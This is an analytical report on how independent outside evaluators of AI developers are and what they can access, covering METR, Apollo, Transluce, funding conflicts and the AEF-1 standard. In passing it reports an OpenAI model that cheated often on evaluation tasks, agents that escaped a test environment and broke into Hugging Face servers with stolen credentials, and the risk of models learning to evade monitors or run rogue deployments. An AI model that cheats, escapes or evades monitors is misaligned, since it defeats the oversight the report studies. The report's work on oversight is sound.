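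Debate may also fail when the overseer is much weaker than the models it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system so much stronger that it would win about ten of every eleven contests. The estimate was 52 percent for debate and 10 percent for finding backdoors in code, and both fell against even stronger systems.

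### Checks by another company's model

A model from another vendor is partly independent of the developer whose model it checks. That developer can't train it to overlook faults, and it is less likely to favour the developer's style of answer. But developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's model outputs. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later stages of training contribute to the similarity.

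*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) advises measuring how much models' errors overlap instead of assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes. A developer could plant 200 faults and have both its own monitor and an outside model look for them. If each missed 20, both would miss about two of the same faults if their errors were independent, and about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The planted faults should include kinds that the checked model might learn to produce, since overlap on easy examples may not predict overlap on those.

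A different vendor also has its own commercial interests. If it sells checking services to the developer, it depends on the developer's business, even though its model has no stake in the result. If it is a competitor, it may gain from finding faults, but also from exaggerating them. If the vendor and developer checked each other's models, they might be lenient with each other. An outside body could reduce these problems by choosing the vendor and confirming a sample of the faults it reports.

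An outside checker usually cannot see the model's internal activity, its private reasoning, or the records of how the developer trained it. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much access to internal activity helps. When they used probes to read verdicts from internal activity instead of written answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The improvement came entirely from better accuracy, since the errors were just as correlated. An outside model that sees only text could therefore be more independent than an internal monitor and still miss more errors.

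Khan and colleagues' experiment suggests that debate could partly make up for missing records. Model judges that could read the story were right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those that couldn't. Debate raised the second group's accuracy to 76 percent, closing about three fifths of the gap, but both debaters had read the whole story. To get a similar benefit, an AI developer would have to give its records to a model rewarded for arguing against the developer.

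Developers may refuse to send such records to a competitor. They could instead run another company's model on their own computers, if that company releases it for download or agrees to install it there. This would keep the records private and give the outside model much fuller access. The developer would still control the model's instructions, the data it receives and who gets its alarms, so someone outside the developer would need to set the instructions and receive the alarms directly.

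## What outside evaluators of AI companies may see and publish

An outside organisation that wants to examine a developer's unreleased models and internal records usually has to accept the developer's terms. Those terms changed quickly during 2026. Early in the year, evaluators mostly tested models remotely and read company-written reports. By November, some had desks at Anthropic or had agreed to work inside OpenAI. They could see much more, but more of it was confidential, so the companies controlled more of the evidence evaluators might want to publish.

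### Publishing with the developer's permission

Much of the record concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and how coarse its questions were.

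Anthropic's report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but had not reviewed whether the company was right to leave it out. Readers therefore got a frank criticism of Anthropic's argument but could not check all the evidence behind it.

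Later that month METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone knowing. This was unwelcome news for all four companies, though a company may accept a finding about the whole industry more easily than one about itself.

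OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

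OpenAI let METR publish this. METR added that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential details. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

A company can easily honour an informal understanding with an evaluator when it finds the evaluator's conclusion acceptable. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The June report therefore can't show how OpenAI would have responded to a conclusion that threatened the release.

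METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. A later model that appeared better behaved might only have learned to evade OpenAI's monitors. METR wrote that it could not rule this out by testing a model before release, because ruling it out required deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

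Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and on how its staff respond to warnings, which an evaluator who sees only the model can't examine. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in this conclusion. But METR had reached a similar conclusion in June, and the break-in is a good example of what release testing misses.

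Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators deeper access in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the company's promise on September 12, when he said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

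### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety within three weeks of Altman's promise: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also METR's technical contact at the company.

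OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its policies, but it did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

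In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news outlet. They added that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But the dismissals could affect outside evaluation whichever account is true. An evaluator needs company staff who will explain what the records mean and what is missing from them. An employee who sees METR's contact lose his job for reasons the company won't specify may tell the next evaluator less. The letter describes current employees as "afraid to speak".

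The three also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and the two signed a new agreement the following month.

### METR inside Anthropic

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team had six members, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave them company hardware, workspace and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic kept no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis.

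A METR review published five days later was done under earlier, quite different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and they say their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review of the text.

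METR's first large study from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, starting in August. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

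METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

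Readers must still take a lot on trust, but they at least know how much, which makes this much better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different figure from the same evidence. The experiments on company valuations and forensic risk scores found bias in this sort of judgement, even among people who were trying to be accurate.

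Access to private material revealed something the public could not have known. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

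The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it matters when a company is deciding whether it has reached a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from telling the public that the company might have failed to notice this.

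### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot with common protocols. The table draws on that announcement, Mowshowitz's account, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

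| Assessor | Subject | Form of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Analysis mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One assessment of that run; a later test of monitors, agreed in outline |
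| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks; one public report; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

**Scope.** OpenAI set the boundaries, but some assessors have considerable freedom within them. METR, for example, can choose its own priorities and experiments within one training run and the agreed access. That run, in which OpenAI rewarded a model for succeeding at tasks, is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour, but METR could investigate it thoroughly and never learn about a worse problem elsewhere. Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than oversight, since its main audience is the researchers whose models it examines. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

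The assessors work on site, so they can see material that OpenAI would not let leave its systems. Apollo will probably have more staff time than METR had at Anthropic, with nearly four times as many hours if all six of its people work full time. Transluce has six weeks, which leaves it much less time to follow up a surprising result. METR and Redwood Research had only six days for their earlier incident investigation at OpenAI.

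**Access.** Transluce may study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read their raw reasoning. It also gets selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts from past training and testing. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

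**Talking to employees.** NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee would therefore have trouble complaining about management in confidence.

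Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it couldn't access the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI could refuse, but Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but when Apollo asks for confirmation, the company also learns what its staff have been saying before anything is published.

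**Disputes.** Transluce must first take a disagreement about access or redaction to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to company executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the part of the controlling non-profit's board that can halt a release. If that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. This is better than being able to appeal only to managers, but the final appeal is still to a body within OpenAI's structure.

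**Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the wording of its report, though OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction could hide the problems that embedded evaluators came to find, since the Hugging Face incident arose well before outsiders normally test a model. The Safety and Security Committee, which has power over releases, will still receive the full report.

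**Delay.** OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Such periods are common in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. They make less sense for a finding about the company's conduct, such as staff ignoring an alarm, because attackers have nothing to exploit. A long delay could also mean that a report comes out after the launch it was meant to inform.

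**Describing the limits.** Apollo and Transluce can both explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce goes into more detail, promising to list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and what difference the refusals made. Permission to explain the restrictions may be the most valuable term in the agreements, because it lets readers tell whether an evaluator found no problems or wasn't allowed to look for them.

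### The September promise and the November terms

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. An employee can ask any colleague a question and come across problems by accident, which is hard for an assessor limited to an approved list of people and files.

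OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing safety claims.

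OpenAI can reasonably defend starting small, since a company that has never hosted outside investigators may not know which permissions are safe to give. But Altman did not promise a small start, which weakens that defence. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but thinks the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to a White House accord that the companies had signed and did not mention Altman's promise. The assessment planned with Transluce for 2027, with broader and deeper access, will be an early test of whether the pilot leads to something closer to what Altman described.

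### An evaluator who needs to be invited back

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot. Both could still lose access by publishing a harsh report, because the developer decides whether to allow another assessment. The prospect of future access can tempt a nonprofit evaluator to soften its findings, much as the prospect of future fees tempts the auditor in DeAngelo's model.

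That temptation may be strongest for people who care about safety. Suppose an evaluator hopes to do five more assessments at a developer, and expects one blunt sentence in its report to raise the chance of losing them all from 5 to 25 percent. Including the sentence would then mean one fewer future assessment on average. An evaluator who believes that each assessment makes the public safer could soften the sentence with a clear conscience, even if fees were banned.

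Adan and colleagues tie independence to control of infrastructure. They ask whether an evaluator can choose its targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue its work as new models appear, and test aggressively without risking its access. When classifying projects, they counted a philanthropic grant as a resource under the evaluator's control, but free credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

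The same questions apply to evaluators working inside companies. OpenAI provides Transluce's devices, computing power and workspace. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR mostly used them to analyse data. Buying its own computers would not make METR much more independent, because the models and records it needs would still belong to the company.

Adan and colleagues recommend renewable access lasting several years. If a developer had to grant access for three years, an evaluator could publish a critical report in the first year without risking its access in the second. The developer could still hinder the evaluator by answering questions slowly or approving fewer interviews, so the evaluator would also need the right to report this.

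METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company without ending their relationship. In May, METR said that Anthropic had failed to support a safety conclusion, and by August METR staff were working at Anthropic. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, and OpenAI later asked it to investigate the Hugging Face incident and then signed the November agreement. A company would also look suspicious if it dropped a well-known evaluator soon after a bad report, which protects METR somewhat but a newcomer less.

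This evidence has two weaknesses. First, METR's overall conclusions in June and November were acceptable to the companies, so neither relationship was tested by a finding that a model was too dangerous to release. Second, METR's assurances that a company's review did not change its conclusions cover only edits made after METR had written a draft. Readers can't see what an evaluator decided not to investigate, or how it would have worded a criticism if it had nothing to lose.

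### Public evidence and private verdicts

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that plans to audit AI companies are advancing faster than the science they depend on. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an agreed way of checking it. But there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' statements on the subject are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face report but wrote this paper in a personal capacity.

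Under those conditions, a private verdict that the risk is low does little to help anyone write a safety standard. Other companies can't repeat the work, and scientists can't tell which parts of the verdict rest on observations and which are guesses. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgement about difficult scientific questions.

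Cotra expects publication to help in several ways. AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists could help set standards, and they have less to gain from faster development than company employees do. Publication would also let other people judge an evaluator's work, so weak evaluators would risk their reputations. A company would then find it harder to choose a friendly evaluator without being noticed.

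METR's November study appeared six weeks after Cotra's essay and fell well short of this ideal. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious argument, because if a report explains in detail how AI doubled one company's rate of progress, that company's competitors may use the explanation to speed up too, which would worsen the problem the report was written to measure. Anthropic also says that some of its information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

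Confidentiality can help evaluators too, because a company would probably show them less if everything they saw could become public. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence with outsiders, and reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures.

Attackers may also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit for public AI models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Having evaluators work on a developer's premises and equipment reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the developer.

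These are good reasons to hide a training method or the size of a computing cluster, but poor reasons to hide that a monitor failed or that a model crossed a warning threshold. The company makes the first decision about which details are sensitive, and it benefits from defining "sensitive" broadly. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but readers can't tell why a passage was redacted.

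Evaluators can disclose a lot even about a sensitive incident. Cotra acknowledges that METR's Hugging Face report described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. But she thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

When publication really would be dangerous, a second evaluator could examine the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed with the first. This would work like the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the second team would check an interpretation instead of a measurement. It would be most useful when the evidence has several plausible readings, as METR's did at Anthropic. The developer should not choose the second team, and the two teams should write down their conclusions before comparing them.

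## Money, shareholdings and careers among AI evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce took none from OpenAI for its pilot, so both need other funders. Other evaluators accept fees. By late 2026, developers, philanthropists, commercial clients and governments were all funding the field. Critics argued less about fees than about what donors had invested in, where evaluators used to work and whom they knew.

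### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some decline and that no payment depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues also wanted payment to be independent of results, but didn't think that was enough.

Outsiders may not be able to find out how much an assessor received. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was under a similar restriction when OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, and in January 2025 it acknowledged that it should have been more open about the funding. Adan and colleagues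 wanted to compare evaluators' contracts, but these were secret, so they had to judge independence by outward signs.

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. The UK government's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

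METR accepts a lot of free model use from developers, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. With $71 million in funding commitments, it could probably pay for much of this use if a developer withdrew it, but a smaller evaluator might have to stop work.

An evaluator with too few donors can become dependent on them, just as it can on clients. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR relies heavily on any one of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* page does give amounts, including three grants worth about $26 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the whole field.

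Some commercial evaluators also do other business with developers. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, asks in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears not to meet this condition. A damaging finding about Claude would hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell, even though Accenture has thousands of other clients to lose, which on DeAngelo's reasoning should make it hard to corrupt.

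### Donors with shares in AI companies

METR refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?* page. That wording doesn't mention investors, or former employees who kept their shares.

Some of the field's best-known donors have invested in Anthropic. According to the company's announcement of its first funding round, in May 2021, Jaan Tallinn led the round and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations among its supporters. Moskovitz co-founded Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money. The announcement doesn't show what the three investors hold now.

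Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures' Anthropic stock grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The figures are Bass's own, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were right. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. However, the list is incomplete, and pooled funds mix many donors' money, so some of their money could reach METR indirectly.

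A grant from a foundation that owns a developer's shares also gives the evaluator a much weaker financial stake than a fee from the developer. Suppose the foundation spends 5 percent of its assets each year and gives 2 percent of that to one evaluator. If a harsh report cut the value of the foundation's shares by $1 billion, and it reduced all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose $1 million a year. The foundation would lose a thousand times as much in assets. The bigger worry is therefore that the donor might pressure the evaluator, or the evaluator might try to guess what the donor wants.

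Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the whole arrangement, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were pollution inspectors. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the public has to be able to trust the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

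Funders' conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover the personal investments of the staff who choose grants. Open Philanthropy, for example, prohibited its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but this did not limit the holdings of its donors.

### What the AEF-1 standard asks

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. Transluce founded it and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines four of its provisions on independence:

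- Section 2.2 says that the developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- Section 2.4(3) covers equity, and would require an evaluator to disclose a stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in it.
- Section 2.4(5) asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

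Only section 2.2 bans a tie outright. The others require the evaluator to disclose ties, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that this alone does little to protect readers.

Bak-Coleman tests the checklist with an invented case. A founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from one of the company's investors. While he is evaluating his old company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. He fears that if he writes a critical report, he will lose the job and never be invited to evaluate the company again, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

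| Tie | Closest provision in AEF-1 | What an evaluator could leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past work | Question about simultaneous employment | A job or consulting contract that ended last month |
| Future work | Question about simultaneous employment | Job talks or an unanswered offer |
| Family | General duty to disclose relevant conflicts | A sister's shares |
| Competitors | Disclosure of equity; ban on control by the developer only | Nothing about equity, but a competitor may have control |
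| Donors | General duty to disclose relevant conflicts | A donor's shares in the developer |
| Future access | General duty to disclose relevant conflicts | Fear of losing the next invitation |

Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist needs more questions. The general duty in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover everything in the invented case, but its weakness is that the evaluator decides what is relevant.

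METR's reports differ in how they disclose evaluators' ties to AI companies. One member of the team behind its November study of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI.

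The provision on control in Section 2.2 mentions only the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. The Forum partly closed this gap in its September 2026 letter, which says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators.

Neither document would bar a minority investment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. It is also unclear whether the investment would bias Goodfire for or against OpenAI, since one of Goodfire's investors competes with OpenAI, which is also its customer.

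The standard can't do much about future access, because a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason. The September letter bans any "reward contingent on the evaluator's findings", so a developer that invited back only friendly evaluators would arguably be breaking that rule, but this would be very difficult to prove.

People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman's first essay by sending him AEF-1, which he criticised in his second. He complains that the standard's roughly 19 pages cite 39 works, nearly all about AI, but don't engage with the long research record on conflicts of interest in medicine.

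### Job moves and personal ties

Someone who has left a developer may still own its shares or feel loyal to former colleagues, and may have helped build what they are now checking. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman points out that Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. Accountants would call this a possible self-review threat, though how serious it is depends on whether the two pieces of work overlapped.

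A former employee may also judge a company more harshly than an outsider would. Wired reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there. A reader who knew only that he used to work at OpenAI might have guessed that he would be too kind to the company.

Evaluators who hope to work for an AI developer are more likely to judge it favorably. Developers can make these jobs more tempting by offering shares, which an evaluation nonprofit can't match.

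Evaluators can also have personal ties to the companies they investigate. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR published its report in late August, and news of the appointment came out by September 9. This timing doesn't show whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment during the investigation, which would matter for the same reason that talks about a job do.

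Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR for disclosing this, but argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

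Whether that comparison holds depends on who at METR is friends with whom. Accountants' rules are strictest about close relatives and people with influence over the accounts, and otherwise let the firm judge how close a relationship is. Sharing a building with a developer's junior staff would probably not disqualify an auditor, but a close friendship with the executive whose report the auditor was checking might. Anthropic's policy for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports is stricter in one way, since it rules out a close personal relationship with anyone at the company.

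In its conflict policy, METR tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether publishing them would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Accountants use a similar test, based on how things would appear to an informed third party. But METR applies the test to itself, and people who share an office and friends may underestimate how much their ties would concern outsiders.

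### Scarce expertise and the rules in older professions

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This defence has considerable merit. METR's website lists only about two dozen technical staff besides its leaders, and few people outside frontier companies have trained a frontier model or know how a particular company's monitoring system could fail. A rule against hiring anyone who has worked at a developer or has a friend there would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a problem.

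Scarcity is a reason to let people with ties work on evaluations, but it doesn't justify leaving those ties out of the report. PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, and medical journals commonly ask about the previous 36. Adding a similar look-back period to AEF-1's employment question would have covered Cunningham's move without keeping him off the project.

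Medicine also has a way to use experts with conflicts without letting them decide. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count an expert's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could do the same by letting a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work while others judge how dangerous those systems are. This would be harder in a team of six than on a large medical panel, and a non-voting expert can still influence the voters.

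The American accounting profession's code is stricter about job offers. An auditor who discusses a job with a client must tell the audit firm and stop working on that audit until the talks end. Under this rule, METR's team member would have had to step aside. The rule seems reasonable for AI evaluators too, because it removes one person temporarily and doesn't shut them out of the field.

US law also has a cooling-off rule that bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. AI evaluators are more likely to leave for research posts than for executive ones, so the same rule would not cover most of the moves that critics worry about.

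Accounting rules on family ties are looser than Bak-Coleman's example might suggest. The US securities regulator disqualifies an auditor whose spouse or dependant holds shares in the client, but a sister's shares generally count only if she owns more than 5 percent of the company or controls it. A founder who gave his shares to his sister might therefore also pass the accountants' test, unless he had arranged to get them back.

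### Shares held by safety staff

Safety staff inside AI companies often have a larger financial stake than any outside evaluator. They usually receive part of their pay in shares, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does. A safety researcher with $10 million in company stock would lose $500,000 if a delayed release lowered the share price by 5 percent. Few evaluators' fees or grants give one person such a large financial reason to approve a launch.

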